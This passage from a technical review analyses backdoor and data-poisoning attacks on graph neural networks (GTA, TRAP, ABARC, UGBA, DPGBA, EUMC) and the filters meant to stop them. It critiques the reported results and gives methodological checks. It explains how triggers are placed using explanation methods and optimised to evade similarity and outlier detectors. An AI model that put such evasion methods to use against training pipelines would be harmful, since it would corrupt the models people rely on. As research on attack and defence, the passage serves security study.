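Yang, De Vel and colleagues tested TRAP on FRANKENSTEIN (molecules), Fingerprint, PROTEINS and WinMal (call graphs of Windows programs, labeled as malware or harmless). They used GTA in the same way, optimising its triggers on a GCN and then poisoning the data with them. The victim's model was a GCN, GAT, GIN or GraphSAGE, first with layers as wide as the surrogate's and then with layers twice as wide. Each cell below gives the average success rate over the four architectures, with equal width before the arrow and double width after it:

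| Dataset | Random subgraph | GTA | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 78% → 68% | 87% → 78% | 94% → 93% |
| Fingerprint | 37% → 31% | 62% → 51% | 73% → 66% |
| PROTEINS | 35% → 28% | 54% → 32% | 64% → 60% |
| WinMal | 52% → 35% | 26% → 18% | 68% → 73% |
| Average | 50% → 40% | 57% → 45% | 75% → 73% |

TRAP does best on every dataset and loses little when the victim's model is wider. Yang, De Vel and colleagues conclude that GTA is sensitive to the victim's architecture. GTA's average falls by 12 points, but the random subgraph's falls by 10 even though it uses no surrogate, so most of GTA's loss may not come from a mismatch between surrogate and victim. GTA also does badly when the victim uses the same architecture as the surrogate, with 41% on PROTEINS and 12% on WinMal.

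These results are far below the 98 to 100% that Dong and colleagues found for GTA on PROTEINS_full, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Yang, De Vel and colleagues made the smaller class the target and attacked only graphs from the other class. Dong and colleagues chose the larger class, which holds 60% of the graphs, and don't mention excluding those graphs from the count. If they included them, a model without a backdoor could have scored around 60%. How the baseline is implemented may matter as much as which attack is being tested.

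It is also unclear how much of TRAP's success comes from the backdoor. An attacker who picks edges that fool a clean surrogate may well fool a clean victim too, and Yang, De Vel and colleagues suggest that TRAP transfers between models for the same reason that evasion attacks do. They did not report how often an unpoisoned victim misclassifies the triggered graphs. On FRANKENSTEIN, the success rate was already between about 60% and 95%, depending on the architecture, with 1% of the training data poisoned, and it rose to between 89% and 100% with 7% poisoned, so poisoning does contribute. But clean models are only 59 to 67% accurate on that dataset, and many of the apparent successes at low poisoning rates could be ordinary errors or evasion.

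TRAP's small edge budget was meant to keep the changes unnoticeable, which is reasonable on WinMal, where the average graph has 1,849 edges. But the average Fingerprint graph has 7.6 edges, so five changes amount to about two thirds of that number. With a single change, the success rate on Fingerprint was only about 25 to 45%.

### ABARC and limits on the trigger

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* points out that GTA trains its generator on the attack loss alone, with no constraint on detectability. Such a generator could give an atom a fractional atomic number. ABARC, an attack by Dong and colleagues, restricts which features a trigger may have.

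For graph classification, ABARC selects 20% of a graph's nodes at random and leaves all edges as they are. It gives the selected nodes identical features, starting from the graph's average for each feature and adding an offset. A greedy search makes the offsets as large as three constraints allow:

- The cosine similarity between the graph's node features before and after the change must exceed a threshold, which is 0.5 in the main experiments.
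- Each value must lie within the range that already occurs in the graph.
- Each value must be of the right type, such as a whole number for an atomic number.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule of ten atoms, each with four features: atomic number, valence and two coordinates. The average atomic number is 1.7. The attacker selects two atoms, and after the search both have an atomic number of 6, a valence of 1 and coordinates of 15.64 and 9.03, with a similarity of 0.703 against the example's threshold of 0.7. All three constraints hold, but the two atoms now have the same coordinates, and they are carbon atoms with a valence of 1 instead of the usual 4. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ABARC can't reach a high success rate if the atoms' valences also have to match their bonds.

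The version for node classification changes the features of the attacked node. It uses GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which inputs matter most to a GNN's prediction, to find the most important 30% of the node's features and sets them all to the same value. It also cuts the node's edges to dissimilar neighbours, because these would dilute the trigger. None of the three constraints covers these deletions, and an attacker on a real network would need a way to remove existing connections.

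The reported settings are also hard to reconcile with the similarity threshold of 0.5. A typical Cora paper uses about 18 of the 1,433 words in the dataset's vocabulary, and its features are 1 for those words and 0 for the rest. After 30% of the features are set to 1, at least 430 features equal 1, so the cosine similarity to the original is at most √(18/430), or about 0.2.

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks with and without randomised smoothing, a defence that deletes random parts of the input many times and takes a majority vote over the predictions. Averaged over three datasets and three architectures for each task, the success rates were:

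| Task | Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | Random subgraph | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Graph classification | GTA | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| Graph classification | ABARC | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| Node classification | GTA | 97.1% | 85.1% |
| Node classification | ABARC | 98.6% | 99.9% |

ABARC clearly withstands smoothing better than GTA, but its larger trigger alone, rather than the constraints, could explain much of the gap. In graph classification, the defender removes 40% of the nodes and blanks 40% of the remaining nodes' features. A three-node trigger has a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of surviving the removal intact. On an average PROTEINS_full graph, ABARC marks eight nodes in the same way, and at least three of them survive with 95% probability.

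For node classification, smoothing makes ABARC slightly more successful. This is probably because the defender also cuts edges at random, which further reduces the influence of the node's neighbours.

A better test of the constraints would measure whether ABARC's triggers are harder to spot than GTA's, but the experiments provide little evidence on this. Neural Cleanse, which inspects a trained model for signs of a backdoor, failed to detect any of the node-level attacks, including GTA. Tightening the similarity threshold lowered ABARC's success rate in graph classification, so there is a trade-off between staying close to the input and fooling the model.

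### What the optimisation costs

*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) puts the cost of one round of bi-level optimisation at

$$O\left((N+1)\, h\, d\, |V|\right)$$

where N is the number of model updates per trigger update, h the size of the embeddings, d the average degree and |V| the number of nodes. One ordinary training pass costs on the order of hd|V|, so with N = 5 a round costs about as much as six passes. An attacker who can train a GNN can usually afford this.

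Triggers that must be valid in the real world can take longer to find. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) finds that attacks which treat molecules as plain graphs spend almost no time on trigger search, partly because they skip the harder task of building a trigger that passes chemical checks. Trying every valid candidate takes much longer, but searching with reinforcement learning adds only modest overhead.

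An attacker who can only poison data also depends on how well the surrogate stands in for the victim model. TRAP's results suggest that a GCN is often good enough, but all the victims in those experiments were two-layer message-passing networks similar to the surrogate.

The attacker must also keep the generator and run it on every new input. This takes little computation, just one pass through the generator and a search for the position. The bigger demand is access, because GTA needs the edges and features of the input as the victim's model will receive them, whereas a fixed trigger can go into a graph that the attacker has barely seen. If the edges or features change after the attacker generates the trigger, it may no longer fit. This is probably why most input-specific attacks became so much less successful when Chen and colleagues added noise to the test nodes.

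TRAP has no generator to reuse, so the attacker has to compute a gradient for every pair of nodes in each test graph, about 305,000 pairs for a WinMal graph of average size. This removes much of the advantage that backdoors have over evasion attacks. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* instead optimises a small set of triggers in advance and selects one for each input.

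## Do explanation methods find better places for the trigger?

The attacks described so far mostly place the trigger at random or, like GTA, search the graph for a suitable subgraph to replace. An attacker can also use explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an input a trained GNN relied on for its prediction, and then place the trigger on those parts or away from them.

### What an explanation method returns

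Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a method that takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and looks for a small subgraph and a small set of node features that are enough to preserve the prediction. The number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially, so GNNExplainer doesn't try them all. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

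$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\left(Y = \hat{y} \;\middle|\; A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\right)$$

Here ŷ is the label to explain, M is a matrix of adjustable numbers, σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Extra terms penalise large explanations and push the weights towards 0 or 1. A second mask weights the features in the same way.

Suppose a model gives a molecule a 95% probability of causing mutations. If removing a side chain only lowers the probability to 94%, GNNExplainer's size penalty drives the weights of the chain's edges towards 0. If removing a nitro group lowers it to 40%, that group's edges keep weights near 1. On a dataset of 4,337 molecules, GNNExplainer picked out carbon rings and the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, which are known to be mutagenic.

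The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature counts for or against a label, as *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) notes. With the loss above, an edge that counts against the predicted label should also get a low weight, because removing it makes the label more probable. A low score can therefore mean that an edge has little effect on the prediction or that it makes another label more probable.

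Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, explain predictions for single nodes by fitting a simpler model to the node's surroundings. GraphLIME collects the nodes within N edges and the GNN's prediction for each. For every feature k, a matrix K⁽ᵏ⁾ records how similar each pair of these nodes is on that feature. Another matrix, L, records how similar their predictions are. GraphLIME then looks for non-negative weights β that solve

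$$\min_{\beta \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{2}\left\| \bar{L} - \sum_k \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)} \right\|_F^2 + \rho \|\beta\|_1$$

where the bars denote centring and scaling. The first term favours features whose similarities match those of the predictions, and the second drives many weights to zero.

Suppose the model gives four neighbouring papers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for some class. GraphLIME gives a high weight to a word found only in the first two papers, because it divides the papers the same way the predictions do. A word found only in the first and third gets no weight. If two words always occur together, one of them tends to get a weight near zero, even though both are equally informative. GraphLIME can't rank nodes, as *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) points out, so it is only useful for triggers made of features.

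### Placing the trigger by importance

In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) used both methods to place triggers. They argue that a random trigger often overwrites a part of the graph that matters to the prediction, which makes the tampering easier to detect. GTA avoids this by searching for a similar subgraph, but exact graph matching can take exponential time. They therefore propose placing the trigger on the least important part of the input.

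Their attacker starts with a clean, pre-trained GNN and a sample of its training data. For graph classification, the procedure is:

1. Draw 5% of the training graphs at random.
2. Run GNNExplainer on each of them and rank its nodes by importance.
3. Replace the edges among the lowest-ranked nodes with those of an Erdős–Rényi trigger of density 0.8, whose size is 20% of the average graph.
4. Change the labels to the target label and retrain the GNN.

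For node classification, the trigger consists of features instead of a subgraph. GraphLIME ranks the features of each poisoned node, and the attacker sets the lowest-ranked 10% to 1. On Cora, this means 143 of the 1,433 words. The attacker poisons 15% of the labeled training nodes, or about 81 on Cora.

Xu, Xue and Picek compared this placement with random placement and with placement on the most important nodes or features. The datasets for graph classification were Mutagenicity, which contains molecules, and facebook_ct1, which contains records of Facebook activity. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the clean accuracy drop in percentage points:

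| Dataset | Model | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | GIN | 98.2% / 2.8 | 93.7% / 1.7 | 97.7% / 2.7 |
| Mutagenicity | GraphSAGE | 79.7% / 1.0 | 73.6% / 0.6 | 82.2% / 0.7 |
| facebook_ct1 | GIN | 100% / 3.9 | 95.4% / 3.3 | 100% / 0.5 |
| facebook_ct1 | GraphSAGE | 64.2% / 2.3 | 67.2% / 2.6 | 69.6% / 2.9 |
| Cora | GAT | 86.0% / 2.2 | 84.1% / 0.7 | 84.2% / 2.0 |
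| CiteSeer | GAT | 96.4% / 1.7 | 95.3% / 1.4 | 96.3% / 1.7 |

Placing the trigger at the least important positions gave a higher success rate than placing it at the most important ones in all six rows, though the gap on Cora was only 0.1 points. It was not clearly better than random placement. The success rate averaged 88.3% for the least important positions and 87.4% for random ones, and the only gains over random placement came with GraphSAGE. The largest gain, 5 points on facebook_ct1, amounts to about nine test graphs, and Xu, Xue and Picek give no standard deviations. Switching from GIN to GraphSAGE had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate by 15 to 36 points.

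The differences may be small partly because these triggers are conspicuous wherever they are placed. On facebook_ct1, the trigger has about 19 nodes and 137 edges, while the average graph has 269 edges. On Cora, the trigger raises the number of words in a typical paper from about 18 to more than 140. A model could learn to react to the number of words alone.

GraphLIME also gives many unimportant features a weight of exactly zero, so picking the lowest 10% means choosing arbitrarily among ties. This would make the least important placement on Cora and CiteSeer close to a random one, which fits the results.

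The claim that this placement is harder to detect is untested, because Xu, Xue and Picek measured only clean accuracy and did not run a detector. The claim is also doubtful for an attack that changes labels. Xu's doctoral dissertation, *Connecting the dots* (2024), suggests checking whether each training graph contains the structures typical of its labeled class. Placing the trigger on unimportant nodes leaves the structures of the original class intact under the wrong label, so this check could still flag the graph. Defences such as *DMGNN* (2024) also use explanations to find triggers.

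### The follow-up study

Xu, Xue and Picek suggested that overwriting important structures makes the classes harder to tell apart, which leaves the model with less capacity for learning the trigger. If so, clean accuracy should fall most when the trigger is on important positions, but in four of the six rows it fell least there. Xu's dissertation acknowledges that no experimental analysis had confirmed this hypothesis.

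Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, looked for a better explanation. They tested only feature triggers for node classification and used GNNExplainer to rank the features. The attacker poisons 10% of the labeled training nodes and changes 5% of each node's features, about 72 on Cora. The original nodes stay in the training data alongside the poisoned ones. The success rates, averaged over ten runs, were:

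| Dataset | Model | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| Cora | GAT | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point in every case. The standard deviations of the success rates were at most 0.3 points, so the advantage of the least important features is unlikely to be noise here. But without a random baseline, the experiment can't show whether an attacker gains anything from using an explanation method.

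To explain the difference, Xu, Abad and Picek checked whether the backdoored model relies on the features that the trigger occupies. They ran GNNExplainer again, this time on the backdoored model and the triggered test nodes, and took the n highest-ranked features, where n is the size of the trigger. The recall score is the share of the trigger's features that appear among them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\text{trigger features} \cap \text{top } n \text{ features}|}{n}$$

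If the trigger has 72 features and 54 of them are among the 72 top-ranked features, the recall is 0.75, while a random ranking would give about 0.05. Most triggered nodes had a recall above 0.5 with either placement. Nodes that received the target label generally had much higher recall than those that didn't, and the least-important placement produced fewer nodes with low recall.

The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger on the most important features, where about one in ten triggered nodes did not receive the target label. These nodes had high recall too. Xu, Abad and Picek suspected that the model was recognising the original class, since the trigger occupied the same features that identify it. They tested this by doubling the size of both feature sets. For nodes that received the target label, recall fell to about half, as expected if the model relied only on the trigger's positions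 in the enlarged set. For the others, recall stayed high, and the model had given all of them their original label.

This supports the idea that the trigger and the original class compete for the same features, but the evidence comes mainly from one of the four cases. The general link between recall and success explains less, since a model that outputs the target label because of the trigger will rank the trigger's features highly.

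The number of features the trigger changes could also explain part of the gap. Assuming the trigger again sets features to 1, it has no effect on words the paper already contains. If all 18 words of a typical Cora paper are among its 72 most important features, the trigger changes only 54 of those features. It would change nearly all of the 72 least important features, or about a third more.

### Shouldn't important nodes matter most?

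In an evasion attack, the model is already fixed, so changing the parts of an input that it relies on should have the greatest effect on its output. In a backdoor attack, the model is still being trained, and it may be easier to train it to associate the target label with parts of the input it has not yet used.

Suppose a classifier treats the word "neural" as strong evidence for class A and gives no weight to the word "copper", which rarely occurs. If the attacker adds "copper" to papers from class A and relabels them as class B, the model can learn that "copper" means class B while losing almost no clean accuracy. If the attacker uses "neural" instead, many clean papers from class A already contain the trigger, and a model that learned to assign them to class B would misclassify them.

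The argument is weaker for subgraph triggers, because replacing the edges among important nodes also removes evidence for the original class. Several attacks do target important nodes. Zheng and colleagues got better results by targeting well-connected, influential nodes than random ones, and *GRAFT* (2026), an attack on GNNs used in hardware security, uses their selection procedure.

The difference in trigger size may partly explain why these results differ from those of Xu, Xue and Picek. Zheng and colleagues use at most four nodes, and a small trigger has more influence on a well-connected node because more neighbours take in the change. A trigger covering a fifth of the graph is large enough to have influence without being placed on well-connected nodes. The two groups also measure importance differently, so they don't mean the same nodes by "most important". The best position probably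 also depends on the dataset, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

ABARC, the attack by Dong and colleagues, puts its trigger on the features that GNNExplainer ranks highest, which is the opposite of what Xu, Abad and Picek recommend for features. It still succeeds almost every time, but it alters so many features that the choice of which ones may hardly matter.

### Which samples to poison is a separate choice

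An attacker chooses which samples to poison and where to put the trigger in each one. These choices are easy to separate in graph classification, where the attacker picks some graphs and then some nodes in each graph. They overlap in node classification when the trigger is an attached subgraph, because picking a node to poison also determines where the trigger attaches to the graph. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* describes its selection of poisoned nodes as a search for the best trigger positions.

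That attack leaves labels unchanged, so it can only poison nodes that already belong to the target class. It trains a GCN on the clean graph and selects the nodes that the GCN classifies with the least certainty. A typical member of the class already contains strong evidence for its label, so the model learns little about the trigger from it. Choosing nodes at random would waste part of the limited poisoning budget on such nodes.

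Other attacks choose representative nodes by clustering or, like *Krait* (Song, Singh and Palanisamy, 2024), score nodes by their neighbours' labels. Song and colleagues criticise earlier trigger generation methods as often random or computationally intensive. Their own score takes less computation, but it selects nodes to poison, so it cannot replace a method that ranks positions within a sample. Both studies by Xu and coauthors choose the poisoned samples at random, so they test only the effect of trigger position.

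### What explanation costs

Xu, Xue and Picek ran their experiments on a laptop processor. Choosing a trigger position with GNNExplainer took 0.65 seconds per Mutagenicity graph, or about a minute and a half for the roughly 145 poisoned graphs. GraphLIME took 0.06 seconds per node on Cora and 0.09 on CiteSeer. The attacker also has to run the explanation method on every input they later want the model to misclassify, whereas random placement takes almost no time.

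Larger graphs are likely to take longer. The whole attack on GIN took 16.7 minutes on facebook_ct1 and 13.5 minutes on Mutagenicity, even though facebook_ct1 has less than a quarter as many graphs. Its graphs have almost nine times as many edges on average, which probably explains much of the extra time, although both times also include training.

In node classification, the computation needed to explain a prediction depends less on the size of the whole graph than on the size of the node's neighbourhood. Ying and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer remains practical on large graphs because a prediction usually depends only on nodes within two or three edges. But well-connected nodes can have very large neighbourhoods. GraphLIME compares every pair of nodes in the neighbourhood on every feature, so 30 nodes require 900 matrix entries per feature and 3,000 nodes require 9 million. Neither study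 by Xu and coauthors measured the effect of such large neighbourhoods, since their largest graph, CiteSeer, has 3,327 nodes.

An explanation method also needs a trained model to explain. Xu, Abad and Picek assume that the attacker can obtain gradients from the victim's model. An attacker who can only poison data can't do this and would have to explain a surrogate model instead.

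## Can the poisoned data be made hard to notice?

Xu, Xue and Picek didn't test their attack against a detector. Other researchers have designed attacks to get past specific filters that a victim can apply to a graph before training on it. A filter can flag edges between nodes that have little in common, nodes with unusual features, or labels that don't fit their samples. An attack that gets past one filter may still be easy to catch with another.

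### Edges between dissimilar nodes

In many real graphs, edges mostly connect similar nodes, a tendency called homophily. For example, a paper on databases mainly cites other papers on databases. A defender can look for edges that break this pattern, because an attacker who ignores the surrounding nodes when choosing trigger features will often create edges between dissimilar nodes.

Dai and colleagues based two filters on this idea. Both measure how similar two connected nodes are by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors:

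$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

Prune deletes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity. Prune+LD (for "label discarding") also discards the labels of the nodes that those edges connected, because a poisoned node keeps its false label even after losing its trigger.

They tried the filters on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, three-node triggers and a GraphSAGE victim. The attack success rates were:

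| Attack | No filter | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph, features copied from real nodes | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Random subgraph, features drawn from a normal distribution | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

GTA had the highest success rate without a filter and the lowest with one. It optimises trigger features only for the attack, so nearly all of its edges probably fall in the bottom 10%. The random triggers have features copied from or modelled on real nodes, and some happen to resemble the node under attack.

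Prune changed the accuracy of backdoored models by only about a point. On graphs without any poisoning, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but not on Pubmed. Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible, but a victim who doesn't know whether the data contain a backdoor has to weigh the possible loss against the protection.

### How UGBA gets past Prune

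UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) tries to avoid notice by poisoning few nodes and making the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to.

Earlier attacks needed many poisoned nodes on large graphs. GTA's success rate on OGB-arxiv was 37% with 80 poisoned nodes, 62% with 240 and 95% with 2,400. Dai and colleagues blame this partly on random selection, which can spend the budget on several nodes that are nearly alike. UGBA selects its nodes as follows:

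1. Train a GCN on the clean graph, and use it to compute a representation and a predicted class for every unlabelled node.
2. Within each class except the target, group the nodes into K clusters with similar representations.
3. Give every node v a score, based on its distance from the centre of its cluster and its number of edges.
4. Take the same number of nodes from each cluster, until the budget runs out.

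The score is

$$m(v) = \|h_v - h_c\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

where h_v is the node's representation, h_c the centre of its cluster and λ a weight. Nodes near the centre are typical of their cluster, so a model that learns to respond to the trigger on those nodes should respond to it on similar ones too. The second term penalises well-connected nodes, because a false label on one of them also misleads the model about its neighbours and lowers clean accuracy.

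Suppose λ is 0.01. A node at distance 0.5 with 40 edges scores 0.9, and a node at distance 0.7 with three edges scores 0.73. The second node is the better choice, even though it is less typical. The paper says that UGBA picks the nodes with the highest scores, but the reasoning behind the formula only works if it picks those with the lowest. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA spreads its default budget of 160 nodes over 39 classes, so it poisons about four nodes per class.

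The trigger generator is a small neural network that sees only the features of the node under attack, not its neighbourhood. It outputs the trigger's features and edges. UGBA trains it with the same alternating scheme as GTA, but adds a similarity loss:

$$L_c = \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\left(0,\; T - \text{sim}(j,k)\right)$$

E_v contains the edges inside the trigger and the edge that joins the trigger to v. With T = 0.8, an edge with a similarity of 0.55 adds 0.25 to the loss, and an edge with a similarity of 0.85 adds nothing. Raising the similarity above T does not lower this loss further, so the generator can instead adjust the trigger to make the attack succeed.

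The attacker has to guess how strictly the victim will prune. Removing 10% of edges takes a similarity cut-off of about 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, but only 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.4 on Flickr. Dai and colleagues set T to 0.8 for OGB-arxiv and 0.5 for the others, so it was never below these cut-offs. They suggest that an attacker can base T on the dataset's average edge similarity without knowing the filter.

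With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, the success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT were:

| Attack | No filter | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75.0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| UGBA | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

GraphSAGE was the hardest of the three to attack, with a success rate of 85% under Prune+LD. Without a filter, clean accuracy was 64.1%, which is 1.4 points lower than the 65.5% for a model trained on the clean graph. GTA caused no such drop, but a victim with no clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice it.

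UGBA did much worse under Prune+LD without its similarity loss, and its success rate was lower and varied more between runs when nodes were chosen at random. The default trigger has three nodes, but a two-node trigger still had a 94% success rate under Prune+LD. With a single node, the rate was only 65%.

UGBA avoids dissimilar edges and poisons few nodes, but it still needs false labels. It chooses typical members of a class to poison, which may make those labels easier to find. A classifier trained on trusted data should predict the true class of such nodes with fairly high probability, so it would give a false label a low one. Prune+LD can't use this signal because it discards labels only where it has found a dissimilar edge.

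### Nodes with unusual features

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vectors. A trigger node's vector can point in roughly the same direction as its target's and still have values far larger than any in the clean data. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) found that UGBA's generator produces such nodes.

Longer feature vectors have more influence when a GCN averages them. In the earlier example of a paper with eight neighbours, the trigger node supplied one of the ten vectors in the average. If all ten point the same way and the trigger's is 20 times as long as each of the others, it contributes 20/29 of the average, or about 69%, instead of a tenth. The trigger's vector can also point in a different direction from the target's, since a cosine-similarity threshold of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the part of the trigger's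 vector perpendicular to the target's is about 17 times as long as the target's whole vector, which is more than enough to change the direction of the average.

A filter that looks at individual nodes can catch such values. The one that Zhang and Dai use, called OD for outlier detection, relies on an existing detector, DOMINANT. This is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each node's features and edges and then tries to reconstruct them. It gets good at reconstructing common patterns and stays bad at rare ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an outlier. OD works in four steps:

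1. Train DOMINANT on the poisoned graph.
2. Remove the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors, and record the threshold that separates them from the rest.
3. Train the GNN on the remaining graph.
4. At test time, remove every test node or trigger node whose error exceeds the same threshold.

A trigger therefore has to get past OD twice, once in training and once in use. On Pubmed, with 40 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers, the success rates were:

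| Attack | No filter | OD |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph, features copied from real nodes | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| Random subgraph, features drawn from a normal distribution | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GTA | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 92.3% | 0.0% |

The random triggers look like clean nodes and pass the filter, but they have little success even without it. Zhang and Dai argue that this difficulty is general, because a model learns an outlier more easily than an ordinary-looking pattern, so a generator without constraints will tend to produce outliers.

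### How DPGBA imitates clean nodes

Their own attack, the Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack (DPGBA), uses the same kind of generator as UGBA but trains it against a discriminator. This second network, f_d, estimates the probability that a node is real rather than part of a trigger. The two networks optimise the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d} \; \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T_P} \log\left(1 - f_d(g)\right)$$

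Here θ_g and θ_d are the parameters of the generator and the discriminator, T_P is the set of triggers and V_s is a set of clean nodes. The generator is trained to lower the second sum. Suppose the discriminator gives a trigger a 10% chance of being real. Its term in that sum is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the generator changes the features so that the estimate rises to 50%, the term falls to log 0.5, or about −0.69. The discriminator then retrains on the new triggers, and the generator has to improve again.

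Benchmark graphs contain natural outliers, and a generator that learned to imitate them would produce triggers that pass the discriminator but fail an outlier filter. Zhang and Dai therefore first run DOMINANT on the clean graph and exclude nodes with high reconstruction errors from V_s.

Ordinary-looking triggers are weaker, so DPGBA adds two further terms. One pulls the embeddings of triggered nodes towards each other and towards those of the target class. The other trains the generator more on nodes that are still hard to attack, multiplying each node's loss by exp(−p), where p is the surrogate's probability for the target label. A node with p = 0.1 therefore counts about twice as much as a node with p = 0.9 (weights of 0.90 and 0.41).

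Averaged over three architectures, DPGBA's success rate on Pubmed was 92.6% without a filter and 91.8% with OD. On Flickr it fell from 96.4% to 94.8%. Because the attack uses DOMINANT to select its clean nodes, a test against DOMINANT alone would favour it. Zhang and Dai also tested it against five other outlier detectors, and its success rate on a GCN was at least 90.9% on all four datasets.

DPGBA hides unusual features but needs more poisoned nodes, with a budget of 565 on OGB-arxiv compared with 160 in the original UGBA experiments. It also uses false labels, and nothing in its loss keeps a trigger similar to the node it attaches to. A trigger can therefore resemble an ordinary paper but differ in topic from that node, and Prune checks for this mismatch.

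To get past Prune, Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity loss to DPGBA, and the attack then succeeded 89 to 95% of the time on the four datasets. The same comparison lists success rates under OD, but these are identical to the rates for DPGBA without the extra loss, so it is unclear whether one set of triggers can get past both filters.

Wang (2025), in *Stealthy yet Effective*, applies the same principle to graph classification, with triggers designed to avoid anomalies in both structure and meaning.

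### Does OD stop GTA and UGBA?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Attack by Yourself*, tested OD on Pubmed as well and found that it had almost no effect on either attack. GTA and UGBA were baselines for their own attack, EUMC, which can send a node to any of several target labels. The two sets of experiments compare as follows:

| | Zhang and Dai | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GTA, without filter → with OD | 86.6% → 0.0% | 86.9% → 88.6% |
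| UGBA, without filter → with OD | 92.3% → 0.0% | 88.9% → 89.7% |
| Poisoned nodes | 40 | 150 |
| Target labels | one | all three |
| Labelled nodes | 10% for training, 10% for validation | 20% in total |
| Victim model | GCN | average of GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE |
| Nodes that OD removes | 3% | not stated |
| OD also runs at test time | yes | not stated |

The victim's architecture can't explain the difference. On GCN alone, Li and colleagues measured 93.4% for GTA and 95.5% for UGBA under OD. Zhang and Dai report zero for GAT and GraphSAGE as well.

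The two papers seem to count success differently, which explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues average the success rate over the three target labels. A model that ignores the trigger gives each node the same label whichever target the attacker wants, so it matches exactly one of the three targets, and an attack that has failed completely still scores 33.3%. Their random-subgraph baseline gets exactly this score.

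Even with a single target, a failed attack should score above zero, because the model gives some nodes the target label anyway. In the Pubmed experiments of Dai and colleagues, GTA and the random triggers all scored about 22% under Prune+LD, which is probably close to the share of nodes that get that label without a working trigger. The zeros under OD are well below that share and appear for every dataset and architecture, so Zhang and Dai may count an attack as failed whenever OD removes the trigger, whatever the model then predicts. That rule is defensible, but the resulting 0% isn't comparable with the 22% under Prune+LD. The rule also can't explain the much larger gap between 33% and 89%.

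Zhang and Dai give GCN as the victim model for their Pubmed table, but its four success rates without a filter match, after rounding, the averages over three architectures that Dai and colleagues published a year earlier. Zhang and Dai may have reused those averages instead of running the attacks again. The main result doesn't depend on this, because their more detailed tables have different figures without a filter and still show zeros under OD.

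The number of trigger nodes might matter more. The Pubmed training graph has about 15,800 nodes, so a 3% filter removes fewer than 500. Forty three-node triggers contain only 120 nodes, so the filter can remove them all. EUMC uses five-node triggers. If Li and colleagues used the same size for the baselines, there were 750 trigger nodes, and the filter would have left at least 250 of them in place. DOMINANT would also have seen many more triggers in training and could have become better at reconstructing them.

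But this explanation doesn't fit the other datasets. On Cora, five-node triggers would have made up almost a fifth of the training graph, but OD still lowered GTA's success rate from 87.7% to 65.0%. On Facebook, a network of pages, the triggers would have made up less than 3%, and GTA's success rate didn't fall. OD did work against GTA on Flickr, where the rate fell from 93.1% to 26.4%, so the filter wasn't simply broken.

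Whether OD runs at test time could also make a large difference. If it filters only the training graph, the attacker's triggers still reach the model at test time, and optimised triggers can fool a model that has never seen them. Dai and colleagues tested TDGIA, an evasion attack that adds optimised nodes at test time without poisoning the training data. It succeeded 77% of the time on Flickr and 66% on OGB-arxiv, even against a GCN with Prune. A filter could therefore remove every trigger from the training data and still leave the attacker with a high success rate.

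It is still unclear whether OD stops GTA and UGBA in general or only under the conditions that Zhang and Dai chose. A useful test would run the same attacks with 40 and 150 poisoned nodes and a fixed threshold, with the filter on and off at test time. It would also report how often an unpoisoned model gives the target label.

The answer also affects the case for DPGBA. In the Pubmed experiments of Li and colleagues, its success rate under OD was 89.5%, about the same as UGBA's. On OGB-arxiv, OD lowered DPGBA's rate from 68.8% to 54.1% and UGBA's only from 63.7% to 62.6%, the opposite of what the two designs would suggest. DPGBA did far better on Flickr, with 79.7% under OD compared with 18.1% for UGBA, but UGBA had only 24.6% there before any filtering. (UGBA loses much of its strength when it has many targets, which these experiments required.)

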